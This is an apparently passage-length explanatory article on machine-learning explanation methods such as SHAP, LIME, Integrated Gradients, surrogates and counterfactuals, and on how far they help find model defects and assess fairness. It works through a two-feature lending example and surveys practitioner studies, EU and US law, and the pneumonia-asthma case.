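# Explanation methods as tools for debugging machine-learning models and showing fairness: what is expected of them and what they deliver

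## What explanation methods compute, and what defects and fairness mean

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and produces a human-readable account of how the model behaves. The account can be a ranking of inputs, a curve, a heat map over a photograph, a small decision tree, or a sentence telling a rejected loan applicant what would have led to a different answer. These methods multiplied during the 2010s, when the most accurate models for many tasks had become too complicated even for experts to understand. Developers use them to look for faults, and companies and regulators hope to use them to check whether a model treats groups of people fairly. Both uses depend on what the methods compute, which is narrower than the word "explanation" suggests.

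### Models, features and training data

A model here is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x), such as a probability, a price or a score. The input consists of features, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word in an email. To train the model, a developer gathers past cases, each with its features and a label, which is the outcome or category the model should learn to predict. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the labels. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The developer then checks the model's performance on held-out cases, which were not used in training.

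Take a lender whose model uses two features, each either 0 or 1: whether an applicant has a steady income, and whether the applicant lives in one of a set of favoured postcodes. The formula is

score = 0.2 + 0.3 × steady income + 0.4 × postcode

and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.6 or more. Applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B. Half of each group has a steady income, independently of postcode. The postcode feature is 1 for 80% of group A and 30% of group B, which makes 55% of all applicants. Only four kinds of applicant exist.

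| Steady income | Postcode | Share of all applicants | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.5% | 0.2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 22.5% | 0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 27.5% | 0.6 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 27.5% | 0.9 | approve |

The average score is 0.57. Weighting the four scores by their shares gives this value, and so does putting the average features into the formula (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.55).

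The lender has an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read its decision rule directly. A person can't do this with a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, or with an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees. A developer needs a post-hoc explanation for these models, which a separate procedure computes after training. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." They use an interpretable approximation instead when the model is complex.

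An explanation that approximates a model can be wrong about it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. It differs from how sensible the explanation looks, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should look bad. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, accept that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, so they ask instead that it be faithful for inputs close to the one being explained. The lender's formula is useful because anyone can check an explanation of it against the formula itself.

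### Defects

A defect is a fault in the data, the training or the learned rule that makes a model behave wrongly in use. Research on explanations deals mostly with three kinds. The simplest is mislabelled data. For example, if a clerk records repaid loans as defaults, the model learns the clerk's mistakes.

Another defect is reliance on a spurious feature, an input that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. If the hospital that watermarks its images also treats the sickest patients, the watermark helps predict disease in the training data, but relying on it elsewhere is useless or even dangerous.

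The remaining kind of defect is failure on a subgroup. A model that is 92% accurate for nine-tenths of its users and 72% accurate for the remaining tenth has an overall accuracy of 90%, which doesn't show the gap between the two groups.

Ordinary held-out testing can miss all of these defects. The held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so they contain the same clerk's errors and the same watermark, and poor performance on a small subgroup barely changes the average. People therefore want another kind of check. But even a faithful explanation can show at most that a model relies on some feature. Deciding whether that feature is spurious requires a judgement about the task. Postcode might carry real information about housing costs or merely stand in for group membership, and the lender's formula would look the same in both cases.

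Faults that turn up in working systems are poor tests of explanation methods because nobody has a full list of them to compare an explanation against. Many experimenters therefore use a planted defect, a fault they put into a model on purpose so that they know what an explanation should reveal.

### Fairness measures

Fairness measures compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. They draw on two legal ideas described in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025). Disparate treatment occurs when people fare differently explicitly because they belong to a protected group. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately harms members of a protected group. Leaving the protected attribute out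 of a model makes disparate treatment less likely but does not prevent disparate impact, because a permitted feature may be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about the attribute. The lender's formula has no term for group, but it includes postcode, and so the lender approves 80% of group A and 30% of group B.

Statisticians have turned these ideas into quantities. Demographic parity holds when every group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. Equal error rates, called "equalized odds" in the technical literature, require the model to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. Predictive parity holds when approved borrowers repay at the same rate in every group.

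These requirements conflict whenever the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 30 of 100 in a second, and that a model approves 80% of future repayers and 20% of future defaulters in both groups, so its error rates are equal. It approves 48 + 8 = 56 people in the first group and 24 + 14 = 38 in the second, so demographic parity fails. Of those it approves, 86% repay in the first group and 63% in the second, so predictive parity also fails. The lender could equalise the approval rates only by making the error rates differ, or by using a model that approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which would be useless. A model that never made a mistake would satisfy equal error rates and predictive parity, but not demographic parity.

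COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a well-known example of this conflict. Anderson and Visweswaran report that its designers calibrated the scores so that among people with a given score, a similar proportion reoffended in each racial group. But the error rates differed by race, so critics and defenders could each cite a legitimate measure. Anderson and Visweswaran think demographic parity is rarely appropriate when groups differ in the predicted outcome, and they prefer equal error rates for medical screening. Their preference largely assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate, which is easier to defend for a urine test than for a record of arrests. They also mention approaches that compare individuals instead of groups, such as requiring a model to treat similar people similarly.

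Checking demographic parity requires only a model's decisions, while checking error rates or predictive parity also requires knowing what happened afterwards. Such a check is an outcome test, which examines decisions or error rates on chosen inputs without looking at the reasoning behind them. Disparate treatment concerns what a decision is based on, which may differ between two models with the same approval rates. If explanations can add anything on fairness, it is probably about disparate treatment.

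### Global explanations

A global explanation summarises how a model behaves over a whole population of inputs, and a local explanation explains one prediction. The distinction matters for defects because a model can rely on a watermark for a few hundred images and ignore it for the rest.

Permutation importance is a global method that answers the question "how much does the model's performance depend on this feature?" scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives the recipe: shuffle the values of one feature at random across the dataset, leave everything else alone, and see how far the model's score falls. Shuffling breaks the link between the feature and the label while keeping the feature's overall distribution. The idea goes back to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models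 are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write it as a ratio:

reliance on a feature = loss with the feature scrambled ÷ loss on the original data

A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means the model's loss doubles when the feature is replaced with noise.

The ratio depends on what counts as loss. In the lending example, approval coincides exactly with postcode, because a good postcode alone brings an applicant's score to 0.6 and a steady income alone brings it only to 0.5. If the lender counts wrong decisions as its loss, scrambling income changes no decision and the ratio for income is 1. Scrambling postcode between randomly paired applicants reverses about half of all decisions (2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%). If the lender measured loss as the squared distance between score and outcome, the ratio for income would be above 1, provided that people with steady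 incomes repay more often. Both ratios for income are correct, because the first is based on decisions and the second on scores.

Permutation importance also describes one model rather than the problem the model addresses. Many different models may predict almost equally well while relying on different features, so Fisher and colleagues compute the lowest and highest reliance on a feature across a whole class of well-performing models. They applied this method to COMPAS, whose formula is proprietary, by studying models that predict its scores. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in those scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one model in their class relies on those attributes to the same degree as COMPAS does, which outsiders cannot verify.

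A partial dependence plot shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect: "what would the average prediction be if everyone had this value?" The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* credits the method to Jerome Friedman's work of 2001 and gives the estimate as

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of case i)

where the sum runs over all n cases in the dataset. One overwrites the chosen feature with the value v in every case, runs the model on each altered case, and averages. With the lender's formula, setting every postcode to 0 gives an average score of 0.35 and setting every postcode to 1 gives 0.75. For income the corresponding averages are 0.42 and 0.72. The differences, 0.4 and 0.3, are the coefficients.

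The result is this clean only when the features are independent. The chapter's counterexample is a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight. To find the average prediction at a height of two metres, the procedure will pair that height with body weights under 50 kilograms, so the curve reflects predictions for combinations of height and weight that almost never occur. Averaging can also hide effects. If a feature raises the prediction for half the population and lowers it for the other half, the curve may be flat, and a reader would conclude that the feature has no effect. This is a problem for anyone looking for failures on a subgroup. Drawing a separate curve for each subgroup helps, but only for subgroups that somebody has thought to check.

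The global surrogate is a third approach, and it replaces the model with a readable imitation. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* lists the steps: train the complex model, collect its predictions on a dataset, then train an interpretable model with those predictions as the target in place of the real labels. The question is "what simple rule comes closest to this model's behaviour?" A number should accompany the answer. R Documentation's *TreeSurrogate {iml}*, which describes a tool that fits a decision tree of depth two by default, measures closeness as

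R² = 1 − (variance of the differences between the two sets of predictions ÷ variance of the complex model's predictions)

An R² of 1 means perfect imitation. Suppose an analyst imitates the lender's scores with a tree that splits once, on postcode. The tree gets an R² of about 0.64, yet it reproduces every approval and refusal. A reader who saw only the tree would know exactly whom the lender approves but not that income affects the score. A high R² also doesn't show how well the original model predicts real outcomes, because the surrogate is fitted only to the model's scores.

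### Local explanations

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) sort local explanations, which explain a single prediction, by whether they identify the most important input feature, the most important training example, or the smallest change to the input that would change the output.

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a score for its contribution to a single prediction. They differ in how they define "contribution".

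The oldest definition still in common use is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one nudges a feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to networks that classify photographs. Near a particular image I₀, they approximate the network's score for a class by a linear function,

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

and take the size of each element of w as the importance of the matching pixel. For a colour image they keep the largest value across the colour channels. The result is a saliency map, a picture in which the bright pixels are those that one would have to change least to affect the score most. A single backward pass through the network computes it.

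A gradient measures exactly how a model's output responds to tiny changes in its input, but it may mislead about larger changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although only x could have moved the output from 0 to 1.

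LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", replaces the infinitesimal nudge with a neighbourhood of finite size. Ribeiro and colleagues first break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or contiguous patches of an image. Their program then makes many variants with some parts removed or greyed out, runs the model on each, and weights each variant by its closeness to the original. Finally it fits a linear model g to the weighted results. In symbols, LIME picks the g that minimises

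Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is a variant, z′ is the list of parts present in it, π(z) shrinks as z moves away from the original, and Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts with a non-zero weight. The explanation is the list of weights. It answers "which parts pushed the prediction up or down, roughly, around here?", and the method needs no access to the model's interior. Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" has a reason that no set of patches can express. And if the model bends sharply even close to the input, no straight-line summary will be faithful. One can at least measure how well the fit matches the model on the variants and report that alongside the weights.

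Integrated Gradients deals with flat regions in another way. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The method accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable network, with a baseline of 0, the path from 0 to 2 crosses the slope, so the variable receives its full credit of 1. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough for a usable estimate.

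The method divides the difference between a prediction and the prediction at a baseline among the features, so the result depends on the baseline. The applicant with a steady income and an unfavoured postcode has a score of 0.5. Against a baseline with neither advantage (score 0.2), income gets +0.3 and postcode gets 0. Against a baseline with both advantages (score 0.9), income gets 0 and postcode gets −0.4. Both attributions are correct, but a lender could use the first to say that only income mattered and the second to say that only postcode did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the same point with the function x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) splits the credit equally, and the baseline (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report the baseline whenever they report an attribution.

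Sundararajan and colleagues hoped to settle the choice among attribution methods by proof. They listed properties that any attribution should have and argued that their method, integrated gradients, was the canonical one with those properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They supply four repaired versions, each of which holds within a stated class of methods, but none determines which baseline a user should pick.

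SHAP rests on a formula from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payout among players according to what each contributes. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* translates the terms: the game is a single prediction, the players are the feature values, and the payout is the prediction minus the average prediction. Write v(S) for the output one would expect on learning only the features in a set S. The attribution to feature i, out of d features, is

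φᵢ = Σ (|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!) × (v(S with i) − v(S))

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when feature i appears, and average over all the orders in which one could have revealed them. The fraction is just the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

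Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a fixed definition of v, only this rule satisfies three conditions. First, the attributions and the base value must add up to the prediction. Second, a missing feature must get zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. Exact computation needs v for every possible set of features, so each added feature doubles the work, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, users rely on approximations. Kernel SHAP obtains the values from a regression like LIME's with a particular weighting, and TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

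The proof does not specify what "learning only the features in S" means. The marginal version fills in the unknown features with values drawn from a reference population, regardless of the known ones. The conditional version draws them only from people who match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Otherwise, the marginal version runs the model on unlikely combinations of features, and the conditional version can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature is informative about one it does use.

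### SHAP on a refused loan

Income and postcode are independent in the lending example, so both versions of SHAP give the same result. The applicant with income 1 and postcode 0 scores 0.5 and is refused a loan.

Before anything is known about the applicant, the expected score is the average, 0.57. Learning that the income is 1 raises it by 0.15, to 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.72. Learning that the postcode is 0 then lowers it by 0.22, to 0.5. In the reverse order, learning the postcode lowers the expected score by 0.22, from 0.57 to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.35, and learning the income then raises it by 0.15, to 0.5. The average change over the two orders is +0.15 for income and −0.22 for postcode. Adding these changes to the average score gives the applicant's score, 0.57 + 0.15 − 0.22 = 0.50.

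For a linear model with independent features there is a shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee give as a corollary. Multiply the feature's coefficient by the distance between the applicant's value and the average value:

income: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.15

postcode: 0.4 × (0 − 0.55) = −0.22

The printed corollary gives the formula's constant term, here 0.2, as the starting point. This must be a slip, because 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.22 is 0.13, which is not the applicant's score. The paper's own diagram of the method starts from the average prediction.

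A steady income adds 0.3 in the formula, but its attribution here is +0.15 because half of all applicants have one, so the average prediction already includes half the benefit. If everyone in the population had a steady income, the same applicant with the same formula would get an attribution of zero for it. SHAP measures how far each feature moves a prediction from the average, and that average depends on the population as well as the model.

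Analysts often average the sizes of these local values over many people to get a global ranking, a practice that Anderson and Visweswaran describe and use. For the lender, the averages are 0.15 for income and about 0.20 for postcode, so income looks three-quarters as important as postcode even though it never decides a case.

Two well-founded methods can disagree. For the function "the smaller of x₁ and x₂", with a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller at every point along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley formula gives half to each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present the example, admit that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

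### Counterfactuals and training examples

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the outcome, rather than dividing credit among the input variables. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) introduced the form into the legal debate with the example of a loan that a lender refused at an annual income of £30,000 but would have granted at £45,000. In general form, the explanation states that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had taken specified other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which yields what the article, borrowing from philosophy, calls the "closest possible world". Finding it requires a measure of distance between inputs, which the article does not prescribe. The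 article recommends offering people several counterfactuals, since the nearest may involve something they cannot change.

Only one change would have led the lender to approve the refused applicant's loan. Had the postcode been 1, the score would have been 0.9. Income is already at its maximum. The contrast with attribution is sharper for an applicant who has neither advantage and scores 0.2. A steady job would raise that person's score to 0.5, and the lender would still refuse, although the SHAP value of −0.15 for the missing income may look like a reason to find one.

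Counterfactuals leave out the model's internal logic by design. The article counts this as a strength because an applicant can use a counterfactual without understanding the model. But it limits developers, because a single counterfactual shows them the model's output for only two inputs, the actual one and the altered one, and almost nothing about the rule that separates them.

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's prediction or behaviour. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare. That is far too slow for large models, so practical methods such as influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

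### Two expectations

These calculations define neither defects nor fairness, so people supply both ideas when they read the output. *Model Interpretation*, a chapter in the software guide mlr3book, gives them some encouragement. The purposes it lists for interpretation methods include improving a model whose data or learned rule turns out to be flawed and assessing whether a model adversely affects certain subpopulations.

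Ribeiro and colleagues give a persuasive early example of why explanations are expected to find defects. In one medical dataset, the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that used the number would perform very well on held-out data, and someone looking at the raw records and predictions would struggle to see why. An explanation of a single prediction would list the patient ID among the reasons. If explanations help find defects more generally, people who do not already know what is wrong with a model should find the fault more often, or sooner, with an explanation than without one.

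People also expect explanations to show whether a model is fair. To do this, explanations would have to differ reliably between models that satisfy a chosen fairness standard and models that violate it. The standard could be demographic parity, equal error rates or the absence of disparate treatment.

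## Who asks for explanations and why: interviews, surveys and legal texts

Engineers are the main people who use explanations to look for defects. Researchers are the most hopeful that explanations will show fairness. Legislators, by contrast, have mostly wanted organisations to give reasons to the people whose cases a model helps to decide.

### Engineers before 2020

In January 2020, Bhatt and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first study of how organisations use explanation methods in working systems. They interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations. Most of these data scientists struggled with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, where else it did badly, and which features they could drop. Those in finance, where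 every model had to pass an internal audit, also wanted something to show the auditors.

The other thirty or so interviewees described what their organisations had already tried. Engineers were the most common readers of explanations, and feature attribution was the most common method, usually with Shapley values. Customers and other people affected by the models rarely saw the explanations. One research scientist recalled that senior managers had pushed for explanations, which sometimes became just a formality.

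None of the interviewees reported deploying a global explanation, although some had studied them in research. The experience of a company that detects drivers' facial expressions on video suggests one reason. Its engineers could check a single video's heat map to see whether the smile detector relied on the mouth region. They found that a detector for raised cheeks also relied on it, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Although the engineers could examine individual mistakes this way, they had no useful way to combine heat maps across 100 million frames to learn how common each kind of mistake was.

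Data attribution was even harder to use. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced each customer's premium. The calculation was too slow, and it kept returning the same few unusual drivers, who influenced everyone's prediction.

A firm that explains credit models for banks compared SHAP with LIME and found that LIME gave explanations that did not match human intuition. Before launching a model, the banks' risk analysts used Shapley values to check that it relied on the features a person would use. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated expert judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. Expert judgement may catch an absurd model, but it is a risky way to choose an explanation method for finding defects. If a model relies on a watermark, a team that prefers sensible-looking explanations could reject the method that would have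 revealed this.

These interviews took place before large language models came into general use. Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. Its members were probably more interested in explanations than most organisations.

### What users say about usefulness

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which 43 researchers and practitioners answered questions about a recent project. Nine of them had used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34. Most questions allowed several answers.

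| Answer | Number of 34 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to increase trust | 20 | 58.8% |
| Wanted to debug or improve a model | 18 | 52.9% |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 3 | 8.8% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 10 | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44.1% |
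| Said explanations helped significantly | 15 | 44.1% |
| Said explanations helped moderately | 11 | 32.4% |

The last three rows are in tension. Of the 34 respondents, 26 found explanations at least moderately helpful and 15 did not know how to check them, so at least seven found explanations helpful without knowing how to check them. Eight respondents had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of these assumed they were because the explanations matched their expectations.

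People in this position can honestly report that an explanation helped, but they would have felt equally helped whether it gave them an idea that turned out to be right or supported a wrong guess.

Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who like explanations may have been more willing to take part. The sample also included 24 academics and only six people from industry. This probably partly explains the low figure for compliance, since academics seldom have to satisfy a regulator.

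The answers also depend on what people are asked. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) approached 94 people who worked on language software and interviewed 15. The interviewees mostly wanted to justify a model's outputs and win users' trust, and debugging came next. All of them had used SHAP, LIME or both, but 11 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. This is compatible with the questionnaire, because a method can be helpful without being sufficient.

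*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 interviews with people who build news recommendation systems at nine organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. Participants did not need any experience with explanations. Nobody said that their organisation used explanation algorithms, although one person guessed that the engineers "probably use everything". Most debugging was manual; one team, for example, picks a few users and checks what the model recommends to them. So explanations may be rare among engineers in general, even if they are common among people who volunteer to talk about them.

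Most research on industrial practice relies on accounts like these. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how practitioners handle fairness, safety, explainability and related concerns. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. People can reliably say why they opened a tool, how long it took and whom they showed the result to, but not how many defects they missed or whether they would have found the others without the tool. That 44.1% reported significant help is therefore good evidence that explanations have satisfied users, but weak evidence that explanations find defects.

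### The optimists' case on fairness

The best argument for using explanations to assess fairness is that approval rates don't show how a lender makes its decisions. A second lender might ignore income and postcode and decide by lottery, giving members of group A an 80% chance of a loan and members of group B a 30% chance. It would approve the two groups at the same rates as the lender with the postcode formula, but only the lottery is disparate treatment. A regulator who saw only the approval rates could not tell the two lenders apart, while an accurate account of each lender's rule would show the difference.

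Optimists also point out that a developer needs to know which feature is responsible for a disparity before choosing a remedy, and that a refused applicant can challenge a reason only if she knows what it is. An explanation might also reveal a proxy that nobody had thought to test for. Baker and Xiang (2023) take this reasoning furthest in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, arguing that explainability is the foundation of fairness, robustness, privacy, safety and accountability because people need insight into a model's reasoning to assess and improve these other qualities.

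The case for explanations is weaker if the regulator can run the model. The regulator could then expose the lottery without an explanation, by submitting pairs of applicants who differ only in their group. Explanations are more useful when nobody knows which feature to vary, but only if they are faithful.

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) sorted arguments of this kind from 175 articles into seven claims. The table pairs each claim with one of the survey's main objections to it.

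| Claim | Objection |
|---|---|
| Explanations help achieve fairness in general | The claim leaves open which kind of fairness, for whom and by what means |
| Explanations let people report whether a model meets a formal measure of fairness | Ignoring a protected attribute does not guarantee equal outcomes, and companies can manipulate explanations |
| Explanations let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on a definition of fairness that authors often leave unstated |
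| Explanations let people reduce unfairness | Suppressing a protected attribute can harm a minority for whom other features predict differently |
| Explanations inform people's judgement of fairness | Companies have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to prompt complaints |
| Explanations make people see a system as fairer | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| Explanations let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common methods may not give people the information they need to correct unfair decisions |

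The claim about formal measures was the most common, and about sixty articles supported it. Seventeen articles supported the general claim, and two criticised it. One of the seventeen described explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness". The lender's formula is a counterexample, because it fails demographic parity even though anyone can read it in full.

The claim about perceptions differs from the others because it can be true even if the model does not improve. Deck and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged fairness mainly by whether the decision favored them, and in which explanations raised trust even though the scenario presented the system as unfair. They suggest aiming for accurate perceptions, so that people consider a system fair only when it is.

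Deck and colleagues conclude that many claims about explanations and fairness are vague, that many give no moral reason for treating a particular pattern as unfair, and that some expect explanation methods to do more than they can. They want authors to specify the method, the kind of fairness, the mechanism and the person who benefits. The lottery argument meets this standard fairly well because it specifies disparate treatment and how an explanation would reveal it. The further claim that explanations guarantee fairness is much harder to defend.

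### Laws that require reasons for a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone by fully automated means, Articles 13 to 15 entitle that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the phrase in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula did not qualify. It suggested that it might be enough to say how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

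Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, gives a similar right to people affected by certain decisions that rely on a high-risk system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation using the system what part the system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated.

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. Because the duty is in the statute, a regulator can't remove it by withdrawing guidance. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must give the principal reasons but need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use scoring systems to pick the reasons.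 The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed.

These two ways of choosing a baseline can produce different notices. In the lending example, the applicant with neither a steady income nor a favoured postcode scores 0.2 and is refused. Compared with all applicants, this person loses 0.15 on income and 0.22 on postcode, which are also the SHAP values, so the notice could list both factors. Applicants who only just pass score 0.6 and have a favoured postcode but no steady income. Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 0.4 on postcode and nothing on income, so the notice would list only postcode.

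### Laws and guidance that require information for organisations

Article 13 of the AI Act concerns a different audience. It protects deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, by placing a duty on providers, the organisations that develop them. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) summarise this as a duty to make a system's operation clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 13 prescribes no particular explanation method. Hummel and colleagues applied the Act to software that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care. They found that the Act contains little about the needs of the clinicians who would use the software, and they conclude that explanation methods alone cannot meet all of its obligations.

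National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed many duties for high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 13.

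Article 86 is in another chapter. The Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, as the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those delayed, so it is unclear whether someone refused a loan could rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect.

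The financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed were working under SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of relying on models that the US Federal Reserve issued in 2011. It called for firms to evaluate whether a model was conceptually sound, keep monitoring it, and compare its predictions with what later happened. The firms saw explanations as useful for evaluating conceptual soundness. They also wanted to make small changes to an input and see whether the output jumped, which would suggest an unstable model. The explanations were for the bank's own risk and legal teams. Regulators can replace such guidance without new legislation, so these interviews describe banking practice around 2020 and may not reflect the rules of late 2026.

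### Giving reasons and showing fairness

A duty to give someone reasons is different from a duty to show that a system is fair. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination and also requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Congress hoped that having to explain refusals would make lenders less inclined to discriminate. This deterrent is plausible for a loan officer who knows that she is discriminating, but less so for a model that relies on a proxy for a protected trait, because the lender can state the true reason without noticing anything wrong.

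In the lending example, the lender refuses exactly the applicants who lack a favoured postcode, so accurate notices would give every refused applicant in both groups the same main reason. Even the full set of notices would not show that the lender refuses 20% of group A and 70% of group B, because finding those rates requires counting decisions by group. A lender that approved both groups at the same rate would still have to give each refused applicant a reason.

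Counting by group requires knowing who belongs to which group, but the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments to the AI Act extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which makes it easier for organisations to test for unfairness.

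## Case reports of defects that explanations exposed

The belief that explanations help developers find defects owes much to a few often-cited discoveries. Four of the best known concern pneumonia patients, photographs of horses, photographs of huskies and wolves, and chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case, some form of explanation showed that a model relied on the wrong thing. The cases differ in whether anyone already knew of or suspected a problem and whether a further test confirmed it.

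### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

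The project also tried a program that learns readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that relied on a model that had learned this pattern might send asthmatics home.

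It took someone who knew that asthma is dangerous to see that the rule was wrong for this purpose. No poor test result led to the discovery, and an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because the held-out patients had received the same care. Treating asthma as protective would therefore have made a model's predictions for them more accurate.

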